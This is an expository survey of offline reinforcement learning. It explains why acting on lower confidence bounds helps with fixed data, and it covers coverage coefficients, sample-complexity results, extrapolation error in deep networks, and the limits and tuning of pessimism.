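Suppose a learner compares a thousand policies. The best is worth 0.80, the next best is worth 0.78, and the learner estimates every value correctly except one. If the exception is the best policy, with an estimate of 0.10, the learner picks the next best and loses 0.02. If the exception is a policy worth 0.10, with an estimate of 0.81, the learner picks it and loses 0.70. The two errors are almost the same size, but the overestimate causes a loss 35 times as large.

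For a point-estimate learner, the guarantee requires enough data to judge every policy, good or bad. Expert demonstrations keep the minimum small but provide little information about policies the expert would never follow. If its intervals hold, an upper-bound learner never underestimates a policy, so the minimum adds nothing to its loss, but it can overestimate a policy by twice that policy's uncertainty.

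A worst-case bound doesn't have to describe what usually happens. Buckman and colleagues argue that on real tasks it probably does, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and there are too few data to judge most policies. Some of the uncertain policies will then look excellent by chance, and a policy picked from among them will probably be bad.

In the technician's example, with one rare action, the point-estimate learner chose wrongly in 8 percent of data sets. With ten such actions, each worth 0.30 and tried four times, the probability that at least one succeeds three or more times is 58 percent. A lower-bound learner with the same widths would still always choose the routine action.

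But a large number of policies isn't enough to cause this failure, because policies share records. The catalog firm, with 64 states and two actions, has about 18 quintillion possible policies, but their values all follow from the backups of only 128 state-action pairs. If every pair has plenty of records, the firm can judge all the policies well. The argument applies to tasks where many state-action pairs have few or no records, which is common when there are too many states to visit.

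### A large data set can leave the error in place

Chen and colleagues give an example in which a point-estimate learner keeps making the same mistake however much data it has. One action has an average reward of 1 and the other 0, and each recorded reward has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Of the N records, N − 1 are for the better action and one is for the worse.

The average for the better action falls below 1 with probability one half. The single record for the worse action is 1 or higher with probability at least 0.15. The two events are independent, so both happen with probability at least 0.075. When they do, the learner chooses the worse action and loses 1, so its expected loss is at least 0.075 for every N ≥ 2.

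The actual loss is higher because the learner can also go wrong in other ways. It is about 0.24 with two records and falls towards 0.16 as N grows. It doesn't fall further because the extra records are all of the better action. They confirm that it is worth 1 but leave the estimate of the worse action, which rests on a single record, as noisy as before.

An upper-bound learner does far worse on the same data. With the width that Chen and colleagues use for this kind of noise and δ = 0.05, the interval for a single record extends about 3.2 in each direction. When N is large, the learner picks the worse action whenever that record is above about −2.2. This happens in nearly 99 percent of data sets, so the expected loss is close to 1, the largest possible.

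Chen and colleagues conclude that optimism-based methods don't apply when the data are fixed, because these methods are meant to guide exploration and no exploration takes place.

### Overestimation in deep reinforcement learning

The examples so far use tables of counts. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which assigns a value to every action, including those that never occur in the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the mistakes in the values of these missing actions extrapolation error. They tested DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to pick the action with the highest estimate. The task was to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot.

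In each of three experiments, they trained an agent entirely on another agent's records:

- For a varied data set, they recorded a learning agent for a million steps while adding large random disturbances to its actions, and trained the new agent afterwards.
- In the concurrent experiment, they trained both agents side by side on the same growing set of records, but only the first agent acted.
- For expert data, they recorded a million steps from an agent that had already finished training.

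The agent that didn't act performed much worse than the one that produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the concurrent experiment, this gap appeared in every trial, although both agents used the same algorithm and the same records. The gap arose because the agent that produced the data acted on its own overestimates, so the results entered the data and corrected them. With expert data, the agent that didn't act soon began to prefer actions the expert didn't take, and failed to learn the task.

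Two years later, Kumar and colleagues measured the size of such errors in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They compared the value each method predicted for its own policy with the value that the policy really achieved. Some of the methods trained several networks and used the lowest of their estimates, a common precaution against overestimation. BEAR keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the method the paper introduced, lowers the values of actions that are not typical of the data. These are the predicted values minus the true ones for three data sets from the hopping robot:

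| Source of the data | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4.3 | −7.5 |
| Mixed policies | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 | −10.9 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 65.9 | −43.2 |

None of these methods acts on an upper bound. Taking the lowest of several estimates is mildly pessimistic, but it still produced enormous overestimates, even with 20 networks. Kumar and colleagues note that methods based on uncertainty estimates had generally done poorly with fixed data, where the estimates must be more accurate than in exploration.

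Sampling noise in a table can't produce errors in the trillions, because the estimated operator is a contraction and the learner can cap values at the highest possible total reward. A network has no such limit unless someone builds one in, and raising its estimate for one action can also raise its estimates for similar actions in other states. Suppose its estimate for some unrecorded action is always 5 percent above its estimate for the recorded one, and the learner backs up the higher value with γ = 0.99. Each round then multiplies the values by about 1.04, so they grow a trillionfold in roughly 700 rounds.

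The learners often performed badly as well. On the benchmark's scale, random actions score about 0 and an expert scores about 100. With the mediocre policy's data, soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, scored 0.8, while imitating the recorded actions scored 29.0. With expert data, soft actor-critic scored 0.7 and imitation scored 109.0.

Soft actor-critic didn't fail on every data set. On data from a simulated running robot taking random actions, it scored 30.5 and imitation scored 2.1. Random data cover a wide range of actions, so the learner had less need to extrapolate, and the random actions were hardly worth imitating. This fits the theory that the damage depends on what is missing from the data.

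These 2018 and 2020 measurements come from simulated robots, so they don't show how large the errors are with current networks. A better network may well extrapolate more accurately, but it could not remove the loss in Chen and colleagues' 2026 two-action example, because that loss arises from plain averages without any network.

### Medicine and other uses with people

Fixed data are most attractive where experiments could hurt someone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education. People are part of the environment in all three, and it is hard to accurately simulate a patient or a student. An online learner would have to try decisions it is unsure about on real people, whereas records of normal operations already exist.

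But such records may contain few cases of an unusual dose. If three of four patients recovered on a rare dose and 280 of 400 on the standard one, a learner would have the same numbers as the technician. Both an upper-bound learner and a point-estimate learner would recommend the rare dose to everyone.

This danger is a prediction from the proofs and the robot experiments, not a documented case of a hospital using such a policy and harming patients. The prediction is plausible because the mechanism needs only uneven counts and a learner that picks the highest value, but the size of the effect in real hospital records can't be estimated from simulated robots.

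A hospital might hope to catch the mistake by first testing the policy on its records. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy. Each patient's weight is the probability of their treatments under the new policy divided by the probability under the doctors' practice. The weighted average of patients' outcomes is right if the doctors sometimes chose every action that the new policy would choose.

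With many decisions, however, very few patients match. If doctors chose between two drugs at random on each of 20 visits, only about one patient in a million would receive any particular sequence. Jiang and Xie show that the error bound for this method contains the factor √(C^H), where H is the number of decisions and C is the largest ratio between the two probabilities at a single decision. Here C is 2 and the factor is 1,024, so it takes about a million times as many patients to get the same accuracy as for a single outcome.

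Methods that use the states can do much better, because patients with different histories may reach the same state and their records can be combined. These methods still need records of the states and actions that the new policy would visit, and a policy chosen for its high upper bound tends to visit those with the fewest records. Steier therefore recommends estimating coverage before putting any learned policy into use. If coverage is poor, Steier advises reporting an interval for the policy's value and waiting for more data instead of deploying the policy.

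## What does acting on the lower bound guarantee?

Buckman and colleagues describe a choice among a thousand actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The first action gives a 1 in 99 percent of tries and has 10,000 records. Each of the other 999 gives a 1 in 1 percent of tries and has a single record. At least one of these 999 actions is almost certain to have a 1 as its only record, and so an average of 1, while the first action's average is almost certain to be slightly below 1. A point-estimate learner therefore picks a bad action in all but about 4 of every 100,000 data sets.

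With δ = 0.05 split among the thousand intervals, the first action's width is 0.023 and its lower bound is about 0.967. Each of the other actions has only one record, so its interval covers the whole range and its lower bound is 0. The lower-bound learner therefore picks the first action. All the upper bounds, including the first action's, are 1, so the actions tie for an upper-bound learner.

The lower-bound learner gets this right even with almost no data on 999 of the thousand actions, because it needs enough records of only the best one. In a process with many steps, it needs enough records of the states and actions that the best policy visits.

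### Pessimistic value iteration

The learner finds its policy with the lower recursion described earlier, which researchers call pessimistic value iteration. In Jin and colleagues' version for H steps, the learner starts at the last step. It estimates every backup from the data, subtracts the width, clips the result to the possible range and chooses the action with the highest result in each state. It then moves back one step and repeats this with the new lower values. The chosen actions make up the policy.

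The learner subtracts the same kind of width that an online learner adds as a bonus, so existing code for optimistic learning needs little more than a change of sign. The width must differ between actions to affect what the learner chooses. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting one large constant from every policy's value would also give valid lower bounds but would leave the learner's choices unchanged.

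Jin and colleagues require only that the rewards and next states in the data came from the process in which the learner will act. The people who collected the data may have chosen their actions in any way, even in response to earlier results.

### Why only the best policy's widths count

For a single decision, the proof takes three steps. Suppose that all the intervals hold.

- The best action's true value is at most its lower bound plus two widths.
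- The learner picked the action with the highest lower bound, so the best action's lower bound is no higher than that of the chosen action.
- The chosen action's lower bound is at most its true value.

The chosen action is therefore worse than the best one by at most twice the best action's width. The chosen action's own width doesn't affect this bound. Among the thousand actions, the loss is at most 0.046. Every wrong choice would lose 0.98, so the loss must be zero.

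The same argument applies to the two-action example from the last section, in which a point-estimate learner loses at least 0.075 on average no matter how many records the better action has. With the width that Chen and colleagues use and δ = 0.05, twice the better action's width falls below 1 once that action has 41 records. A wrong choice would lose exactly 1, so with at least that many records the lower-bound learner chooses the better action whenever the intervals hold.

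For a process with several steps, let a* be the best policy's action in state s at step h. Then

L_h(s) ≥ (B̂L_{h+1})(s,a*) − w_h(s,a*) ≥ (BL_{h+1})(s,a*) − 2w_h(s,a*)

The first inequality holds because L_h(s) is the largest entry for state s, so it is at least the entry for a*. Clipping preserves this inequality because raising an entry to zero cannot lower L, and no entry exceeds the largest possible value if the intervals hold. The second inequality holds because the estimated backup is at most one width below the true one.

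The best value V*_h(s) is the true backup of V*_{h+1} for the same action. Subtracting the two lines cancels the reward. The gap between V* and L at one step is therefore at most two widths plus the average gap at the next step, which is the inequality used earlier. Over all H steps, this adds up to

V*_1(s₁) − L_1(s₁) ≤ 2 E_π*[w_1(s₁,a₁) + … + w_H(s_H,a_H)]

The true value of the learner's policy is at least L_1(s₁), so its suboptimality is also at most the right-hand side. Of the three parts of the loss from the last section, only the intrinsic uncertainty remains.

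For the technician who must open a unit and then choose an action, the bound is 2 × (0.148 + 0.9 × 0.074), or 0.43. The upper-bound learner's bound was 1.63 because it adds up the widths along that learner's own path. The lower-bound learner's bound adds them along the best policy's path, which depends only on the process, so a gap in the data off that path can't lead the learner there.

Actions that the best policy never takes still widen the other actions' intervals slightly, because the failure probability has to cover every action's interval. If the technician had a thousand actions instead of two, the routine action's width would rise from 0.074 to 0.115.

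A learner can also subtract only a share α of each width. Buckman and colleagues bound the loss in this case by the sum of two terms. The first is 1 + α times the summed widths of a good policy, plus the amount by which that policy falls short of the best. The second is 1 − α times the largest sum of widths for any policy. The second term disappears only at α = 1 (full pessimism), so the bound is lowest there, although Buckman and colleagues note that the best-performing α generally lies between 0 and 1.

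### The coverage coefficient

To turn widths into a number of records, one has to know how well the data cover the best policy's path. Rashidinejad and colleagues introduced a measure for this in 2021, the single-policy concentrability coefficient, or coverage coefficient C* for short. Write d*(s,a) for the share of the best policy's visits that go to state s and action a, counting a visit t periods ahead with weight γ^t. Write d(s,a) for the share of the records with that state and action. Then

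C* = max over s and a of d*(s,a) / d(s,a)

Strictly, d is the distribution from which the records come, and the shares in a large data set approximate it.

In the catalog example, the best policy mails to everyone. A customer who starts out active and always gets a catalog is active for 45.8 percent of the discounted periods and lapsed for the rest. Suppose that the firm has usually skipped lapsed customers:

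| State and action | Share of best policy's visits | Share of records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, mail | 45.8% | 50% | 0.9 |
| Active, skip | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| Lapsed, mail | 54.2% | 2% | 27.1 |
| Lapsed, skip | 0% | 38% | 0 |

The coefficient C* is 27.1, and it comes entirely from the 2 percent of records in which the firm mailed to a lapsed customer. If the firm had mailed to half of its lapsed customers, such records would make up 20 percent of the data and C* would be 2.7.

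Each column of shares adds up to 1, so the ratio can't be below 1 everywhere, and C* is at least 1. It equals 1 only when the records follow the best policy exactly, and it is infinite if the records lack anything the best policy does. Records of skipping active customers don't matter. Older analyses would have needed them too, because they required good coverage of every policy.

For a single decision, C* is 1 divided by the best action's share of the records. It is 1.1 for the thousand actions, even though 999 of them are almost untested. The best action has about N/C* of the N records, so its confidence width is of order √(C*/N), and about C*/ε² records bring the loss below ε. For a given C*, the number of records needed grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. The learner doesn't need C* as an input, because it computes its widths from the counts.

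### How many records are enough

With discounting, the bound on the loss is 2/(1−γ) times the average width over the best policy's visits. Chen and colleagues turn this into a sample size, and the main steps are short if one ignores constants and logarithms:

- The count for a state and the best policy's action there is about N × d(s,a), which is at least N × d*(s,a)/C*.
- The main part of a Bernstein width, √(variance/n), is then at most √(C* × variance / (N × d*(s,a))).
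- Weighting each width by d*(s,a) and adding up over S states gives at most √(C*/N) × √(S × average variance), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
- The average variance along the best policy's path is at most of order 1/(1−γ).

Multiplying by 1/(1−γ) makes the loss of order √(S·C*/((1−γ)³N)). To keep it below ε, the learner needs about

N = S·C* / ((1−γ)³ε²)

records. The actual proof is longer because the widths contain estimated variances and because the learner's table depends on the same data.

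No method can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors. To prove this, Chen and colleagues construct a family of processes in which all states but one give a reward of 1 per period. In each of these states, one action keeps the process in the same state with a probability slightly above γ, and the other with a probability slightly below γ. When the process leaves, it usually moves to the remaining state, where the reward is only 4/7. The learner must infer from the data which action is better in each state.

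The two probabilities differ by an amount of order (1−γ)²ε, and the variance of the stay-or-leave outcome is about 1−γ. Telling the actions apart takes roughly 1/((1−γ)³ε²) records per state, which is the variance divided by the squared difference. Only about one record in C* comes from these S − 1 states, so the total is again S·C*/((1−γ)³ε²). With too few records, any method loses more than ε with probability at least one quarter on some process in the family.

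Hoeffding widths use the squared range, 1/(1−γ)², in place of the average variance, which is of order 1/(1−γ), and this multiplies the required number of records by 1/(1−γ). The first analysis of the algorithm also used fresh records in each of roughly 1/(1−γ) rounds, which multiplies the number by the same factor again. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives these two causes for the difference between that older result, which has (1−γ)⁵ in the denominator, and the current one.

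A learner that can sample any state and action at will needs about S·A/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. The table compares the formulas for 64 states, 20 actions, C* = 2 and an allowed loss of 10 percent of the highest possible value. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Setting | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, Bernstein widths | 128,000 | 1.28 million |
| Sampling at will | 1.28 million | 12.8 million |
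| Fixed data, Hoeffding widths, fresh records each round | 12.8 million | 12.8 billion |

Fixed data can need fewer records than free sampling when the data concentrate on what the best policy does. They do so here, with C* = 2, while a learner that samples freely must test all 20 actions in every state. The comparison also slightly favors fixed data, because the fixed-data guarantee is an average over a given mix of starting states, while the free-sampling guarantee holds for every starting state at once. The advantage generally reverses once C* exceeds the number of actions. The catalog firm has two actions and a C* of 27, so it would need more than ten times as many records with fixed data as with free sampling.

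These figures are useful for comparing methods, but not for planning a study. *Settling the Sample Complexity* proves that the data suffice when the constant is about 3 million, but the constant in its lower limit is 1/25,088, and the true constant could lie anywhere between them.

C* can also understate the quality of the data. Suppose a process has 1,000 states and two actions, the records are spread evenly over the 2,000 state-action pairs, and the best policy spends 90 percent of its time in one state. The pair made up of that state and the action the policy takes there has 0.05 percent of the records, so C* is 1,800. But the learner needs only one good estimate for that pair, however often the policy returns to it. A clipped version of the coefficient therefore caps each pair's share of the policy's visits at 1/S, where S is the number of states. The sample-size result also holds with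 the clipped coefficient, which here is 2, the number of actions. This gives the same sample size as when the learner can sample any pair at will.

### Learning without a transition model

Pessimistic value iteration needs the estimated transition probabilities for every state and action. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, a full table of them has 200 million entries. Q-learning stores only the value of each action in each state at each step, which is 200,000 numbers here, and updates one of them for each record it reads.

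Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to this method. When the learner reads its n-th record of taking action a in state s at step h, it makes the change

Q_h(s,a) ← (1 − η) Q_h(s,a) + η (r + V_{h+1}(s′) − b)

Here r and s′ are the reward and next state in the record, b is a penalty that shrinks as 1/√n, and η = (H+1)/(H+n) is the weight of the new record. The learner then raises the state's value V_h(s) to the highest Q_h(s,a) if that is higher than the current value. V_h(s) remains a valid lower bound because the larger of two valid lower bounds is also valid. The learner goes through the data only once.

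Much of the method's inefficiency comes from its weights. With H = 10, the hundredth record gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average. Recent records have to count for more because the early ones used next-state values that were still close to zero. But this makes the estimate depend mostly on the latest data, so it is noisier than an average over all n records and needs a larger penalty.

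Shi and colleagues prove that H⁶SC*/ε² records are enough, up to logarithmic factors, while any method needs at least H⁴SC*/ε². For H = 20 steps, these differ by a factor of 400. With discounting, the required number of records scales as 1/(1−γ)⁵ for Hoeffding penalties and 1/(1−γ)⁴ for Bernstein penalties, though the Bernstein result holds only when ε is small enough.

A second version of the algorithm reduces the noise. It works in epochs, each twice as long as the last, and keeps a reference table of values fixed during each epoch. The learner splits every next-state value into the reference value and the difference from it. The reference values don't change during an epoch, so the learner can average them over many records. Only the difference needs the heavier weighting of recent records, and it varies little once the learner's table is close to the reference.

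This version needs H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁵SC*/ε records, which matches the lower limit once ε is at most 1/H. With 20 steps, 1/H is a loss of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 20. With 64 states and C* = 2, reaching that accuracy requires about 8 billion records, again without constants and logarithms. Pessimistic value iteration with Bernstein widths matches the limit for every ε. Chen and colleagues consider it open whether a method that stores no model can also do this while still using less memory.

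### Tests on a grid and in simple games

Buckman and colleagues tested these ideas on an 8-by-8 grid, where the learner can move in four directions. Each move goes in a random direction with probability 0.2, and each combination of square and move has its own probability of giving a reward of 1. They compared a point-estimate learner, a lower-bound learner and an imitation learner, which takes actions in the same proportions as in the data. A fourth learner, called proximal, subtracts a penalty for departing from the actions in the data, regardless of how much data there is.

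In the first experiment, each data set had 2,000 transitions, or fewer than eight on average for each of the 256 combinations. The policy that produced the data ranged from random to optimal. In the second experiment, the data came from a policy that mixed optimal and random actions equally, and the number of samples ranged from 1 to 200,000. The results are averages over 1,000 trials, and their trends agreed with the theory:

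| Learner | As the data come from a better policy | As the data grow |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Improves | Stays at the level of the data |
| Point-estimate | Gets worse, because many actions have no records | Approaches the best policy |
| Proximal | Improves, somewhat ahead of imitation | Stays short of the best policy |
| Lower-bound | Does well if the data cover good policies | Approaches the best policy |

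The lower-bound learner did best overall. But its widths had no proven failure probability, because Buckman and colleagues folded the constants into α and chose α = 1 after a simple manual search. So the experiment supports subtracting more where the counts are low, but it doesn't test the guarantee. Buckman and colleagues also point out that tuning α requires trying policies in the real process, which a learner with fixed data can't do.

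Buckman and colleagues then ran tests on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, using neural networks and 500,000 transitions per data set. The data came from policies between near-optimal and random. They used the proximal pessimistic learner because they knew of no way to compute useful widths for a neural network. This learner in effect treats any departure from the data's policy as completely uncertain.

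The point-estimate learner did well on random data and poorly on data from a near-optimal policy. Imitation did better when the data came from better policies. The pessimistic learner successfully copied near-optimal behavior and improved somewhat on the behavior in more varied data.

In the game Freeway, though, the learner with the proximal penalty barely beat imitation, while the point-estimate learner was close to optimal at intermediate levels of randomness. A likely reason is that the proximal penalty, unlike a width based on counts, doesn't shrink as records accumulate, so it kept the learner near a mediocre policy when the data were good enough to find a much better one.

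The evidence from the games is weaker than the evidence from the grid. Buckman and colleagues ran only three trials per setting, performance varied widely during training, and they tuned the settings on one game, Breakout, before using them on all four.

### When the guarantee is weak

The proof depends on valid intervals. Suppose someone had recorded each of the technician's four tries of the rare action a hundred times. The learner would count 300 successes in 400 tries and compute a lower bound of 0.676, which is higher than the routine action's 0.626. It would choose the rare action and lose 0.40 per job, as the upper-bound learner did.

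Valid intervals are of limited help if the data miss part of the best policy's path. If the catalog firm had never mailed to a lapsed customer, C* would be infinite. The lower bound for mailing to one would be the lowest possible value, so the learner would always skip lapsed customers. An active customer would then be worth $8.62 instead of $10.

The learner still does well compared with policies that the data do cover. The proof works for any policy, not just the best one, so the learner falls short of any policy by at most twice the summed widths along that policy's path. With enough records of its other actions, the catalog firm would get close to the $8.62, which is the most it can earn without mailing to lapsed customers.

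The learner can't calculate C* from the data alone, because C* depends on where the best policy leads. But the learner can bound its loss by running both recursions on the same data. If the intervals hold, its policy is worth at least L and the best policy at most U, so the loss is at most U − L. For the technician, this bound is 1 − 0.415 = 0.585, although the lower-bound policy is the best one, so its actual loss is zero.

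## Is the lower bound always the better choice with fixed data?

Suppose the true success rate of the technician's rare action is 90 percent instead of 30, and the data again contain four tries of it. The lower-bound learner still never chooses the rare action, so it loses 0.20 on every job. The point-estimate learner chooses it in about 95 percent of data sets.

| Learner | Average loss per job if the rare action succeeds 30% of the time | Average loss per job if it succeeds 90% of the time |
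|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound | 0.304 | Less than 0.001 |
| Point-estimate | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Lower-bound | 0 | 0.200 |

If the two success rates are equally likely, the point-estimate learner does best. It loses 0.022 on average, compared with 0.100 for the lower-bound learner and 0.152 for the upper-bound learner. The lower-bound learner does best only if the probability that the rare action is the worse one is above 85 percent. Buckman and colleagues' case for pessimism rests on a similar belief, that bad policies vastly outnumber good ones.

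### Equal in the worst case

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares the three learners on bandits with fixed data. Each learner scores every action by its average reward plus α/√n and picks the action with the highest score. A negative α makes the learner pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 gives the point-estimate learner. For k actions, the width of each interval is β/√n, with β = √(2 ln(k/δ)).

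They proved that every α between −β and β gives the same worst-case guarantee, a loss of order β/√n_min, where n_min is the smallest count of any action. If the intervals hold, each average is off by at most β/√n, and the adjustment adds at most the same amount. Every score is then within 2β/√n_min of the truth, so picking the highest one loses at most 4β/√n_min, whatever the sign of α. No other rule can do much better in the worst case. The least-tried action may be slightly better or worse than the rest, and there are too few records of it to tell which, so every rule risks a loss of order 1/√n_min.

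*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) shows that the smallest count still limits the worst-case regret of any method that has time for only a few extra trials.

These results don't conflict with the coverage guarantee, because the two are worst cases over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and let any action be the best, even the one with the fewest records, whereas the coverage guarantee is for a fixed level of coverage of the best policy. In the technician's data, C* is 1.01 if the routine action is best and 101 if the rare one is. If the rare action is best, the guarantee only limits the loss to twice that action's width, or 1.48, so a loss of 0.20 is well within the limit.

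Which learner does best depends on which actions have many records. According to the bounds that Xiao and colleagues derive, the lower-bound learner does well if at least one good action has many records. The upper-bound learner needs many records of every action that is worse than some good one, and the point-estimate learner needs both. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have many records, the lower-bound learner has a better bound than the upper-bound learner in at least 251 of 252 cases. With only two actions, the two learners are equally likely to have the better bound. In simulations, the share of problems on which the lower-bound learner was the best of the three approached 100 percent as the number of actions grew. Real records often come from people who favored actions they believed to be good, which helps the lower-bound learner further.

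No rule can be close to the best on every problem. For any rule, Xiao and colleagues construct problems on which it loses arbitrarily many times as much as some other rule with a near-optimal worst case. They therefore propose a standard that divides the loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when that action is already known. Under this standard, the lower-bound learner is nearly optimal, while the other two can do arbitrarily badly.

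In the technician's case, if the routine action is best, its estimated value is typically off by about 0.02, and the upper-bound learner's average loss of 0.304 is 13 times that error. If the rare action is best, its estimate is typically off by 0.15, so the lower-bound learner's loss of 0.20 is similar to the error. This standard allows large losses when the best action has few records, which is where pessimism fails. The standard suits someone who can accept missing an unproven improvement but not abandoning a well-documented good action.

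### Too much pessimism

Suppose the technician has a third action, with 80 successes in 100 tries. Its lower bound is 0.652, so the lower-bound learner prefers it to the routine action. Doubling all the widths to be safe lowers the bounds to 0.504 for the third action and 0.552 for the routine one, and the learner goes back to the routine action. Wider intervals make the choice depend more on the counts and less on the rewards, so a very pessimistic learner ends up imitating whatever is most common in its data. In a long process, all the lower bounds may drop to zero, which leaves the learner no basis for choosing.

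If more than half of the records are of the best action, which means C* is below 2, a learner can find that action by picking the most frequent one, without looking at the rewards. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that this form of imitation can achieve a better rate in bandits than the lower bound does. But a learner that only imitates can't improve on its data.

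Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, measured the effect of the penalty's size on simulated robots. They trained a learner with no penalty and then added penalties proportional to the disagreement among its learned models of the robot. These are the average scores on two groups of data sets, on a scale where an expert scores about 100:

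| Size of penalty | 12 data sets from the D4RL benchmark | 9 data sets from the NeoRL benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Heavy penalties did the most harm on data from poor policies, where the learner has the most to gain by departing from the data. But results on individual data sets differed widely from the averages. On one data set from a mediocre policy for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on the data set, and a learner with fixed data has to find it without trying out the policies it learns.

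### Why the degree of pessimism is hard to tune

One way to choose the width of the confidence bounds is to train policies with several widths and estimate each policy's value from held-out data. Jiang and Xie point out that the estimation method has its own settings, and that tuning them requires another way to check values.

Checking values directly against the records can also mislead. Suppose a job starts with a step that earns nothing and then leads, with equal probability, to an easy unit that always earns 1 or a hard unit that always earns 0. The correct values are 0.5 for the first step, 1 for the easy unit and 0 for the hard one. A natural check compares each value with the reward plus the next value in every record. At the first step, the correct value is always off by 0.5, because the next value is either 1 or 0. If half the records are of the first step, the average squared error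 is 0.125. If the units are wrongly valued at 0.75 and 0.25 instead, the error in every record is only 0.25, and the average squared error falls to 0.0625. The wrong values score better because they make the next step look less random than it is.

Ni and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing two settings for each data set according to how well the policies performed in the real simulator. They note that this is common on these benchmarks, including for the pessimistic methods they compare with. Their scores and those of the pessimistic methods may therefore be higher than a learner could reach with fixed data alone.

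Pessimists can reply that a formula such as Hoeffding's sets the width without tuning. This works for small tables of counts, although the resulting width is often larger than the one that performs best. They can also make excessive pessimism less harmful. Jiang and Xie describe a learner that maximizes its worst-case improvement over a reference policy, such as current practice, across the set of all models consistent with the data. Keeping the reference policy always gives an improvement of zero, so the learner never does worse than the reference if the true model is in the set. This holds even if the set is too large, though the learner may then miss an improvement.

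### Taking the worst case once

Penalizing every state separately means assuming the worst at all of them at once, even when the errors can't all occur together. Suppose a job leads equally often to two kinds of unit, and one unknown setting determines both success rates. The first kind succeeds with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x, so the job succeeds half the time whatever x is. But if we know from the data only that x lies between 0.3 and 0.7, each kind has a lower bound of 0.3, and averaging these gives the job a lower bound of 0.3 too.

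Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by taking the worst case only at the starting state. For each policy π, they keep the set F_π of all value functions that fit the data, and then choose

π̂ = argmax over π of [ min over f in F_π of f(s₀, π) ]

where f(s₀, π) is the value that f gives to following π from the starting state s₀. Each function must be approximately consistent with the Bellman backups everywhere, so it can't combine a low value for one state with a low value for another if the two don't fit together. In the example, every function in the set gives the job a value of 0.5.

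To decide whether a function fits, Xie and colleagues correct the misleading check described above. They take the function's average squared miss and subtract the smallest average squared miss that any allowed function could achieve on the same targets (rewards plus next values). For the correct values in the example, both numbers are 0.125, so the difference is zero. For the wrong values, the difference is 0.0625 − 0.031, or about 0.031. With enough data, the learner can tell the correct values from the wrong ones.

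The proof follows the one for a single decision, with policies replacing actions and the lowest and highest values in each policy's set replacing the ends of an interval. If every policy's set includes its true value function, the learner falls short of any policy π by at most the difference between the highest and lowest values in π's set at the starting state.

The gain is clearest when values are weighted sums of d known features of the state and action. If there are few actions, the number of records needed is then smaller by a factor of about d than with Jin and colleagues' method, which subtracts a penalty at each state. With 100 features, that is about a hundredth as many records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

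The drawback is that the exact method isn't feasible to compute, because it would have to find the worst-case function for every possible policy. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version, which finds a pessimistic function for the current policy, shifts probability towards the actions to which this function assigns high values, and repeats. Its guarantee is weaker. Halving the error bound takes four times as much data with the exact method. With the practical version, it takes eight times as much if the functions are weighted sums of features, and 32 times as much in general. With neural networks, even the practical version requires a difficult optimization, and Jiang and Xie note that existing implementations use simpler updates that the proof doesn't cover.

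### Averaging over the possibilities

A Bayesian learner updates a prior belief with the data and chooses the action with the highest expected value, rather than preparing for the worst case. With the technician's earlier prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, this learner picks the rare action only after four successes in four tries. Its average loss per job is 0.003 if the true rate is 0.30 and 0.069 if the true rate is 0.90. In each case, the loss is between those of the point-estimate and lower-bound learners. One argument for the lower bound is that its guarantee holds for any true rate, while the Bayesian result depends on the prior.

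In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) argue that lower bounds are the wrong choice for keeping regret small. In a simple case of the kind they analyze, one action is known to be worth 0, and the learner believes each of the others is worth 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner that subtracts slightly more than two standard deviations from each average picks the known action, although each alternative has about a 98 percent chance of being better. In tests on artificial bandits, Petrik and colleagues found that no penalty size did better than picking the highest expected value. They accept, however, that the lower bound is right for someone who mainly wants to limit how low the reward can be.

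Even a cautious decision maker may want to limit regret, the reward lost by not using the better action. The technician's intervals are [0.626, 0.774] for the routine action and [0.010, 1] for the rare one. Always using the routine action could lose up to 0.374 per job, and always using the rare one up to 0.764. Choosing the rare action at random for about a third of jobs reduces the largest possible expected loss to 0.251. The lower-bound learner doesn't randomize this way because it maximizes only the reward it can guarantee.

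Averaging can help more when the policy can react to its own results. Ni and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions over 100 rounds. The data contain only the first action, which is rewarded half the time. A learner with a large enough penalty always takes that action. A Bayesian learner with memory briefly tries the other and then settles on whichever looks better, so it loses a little if the new action is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

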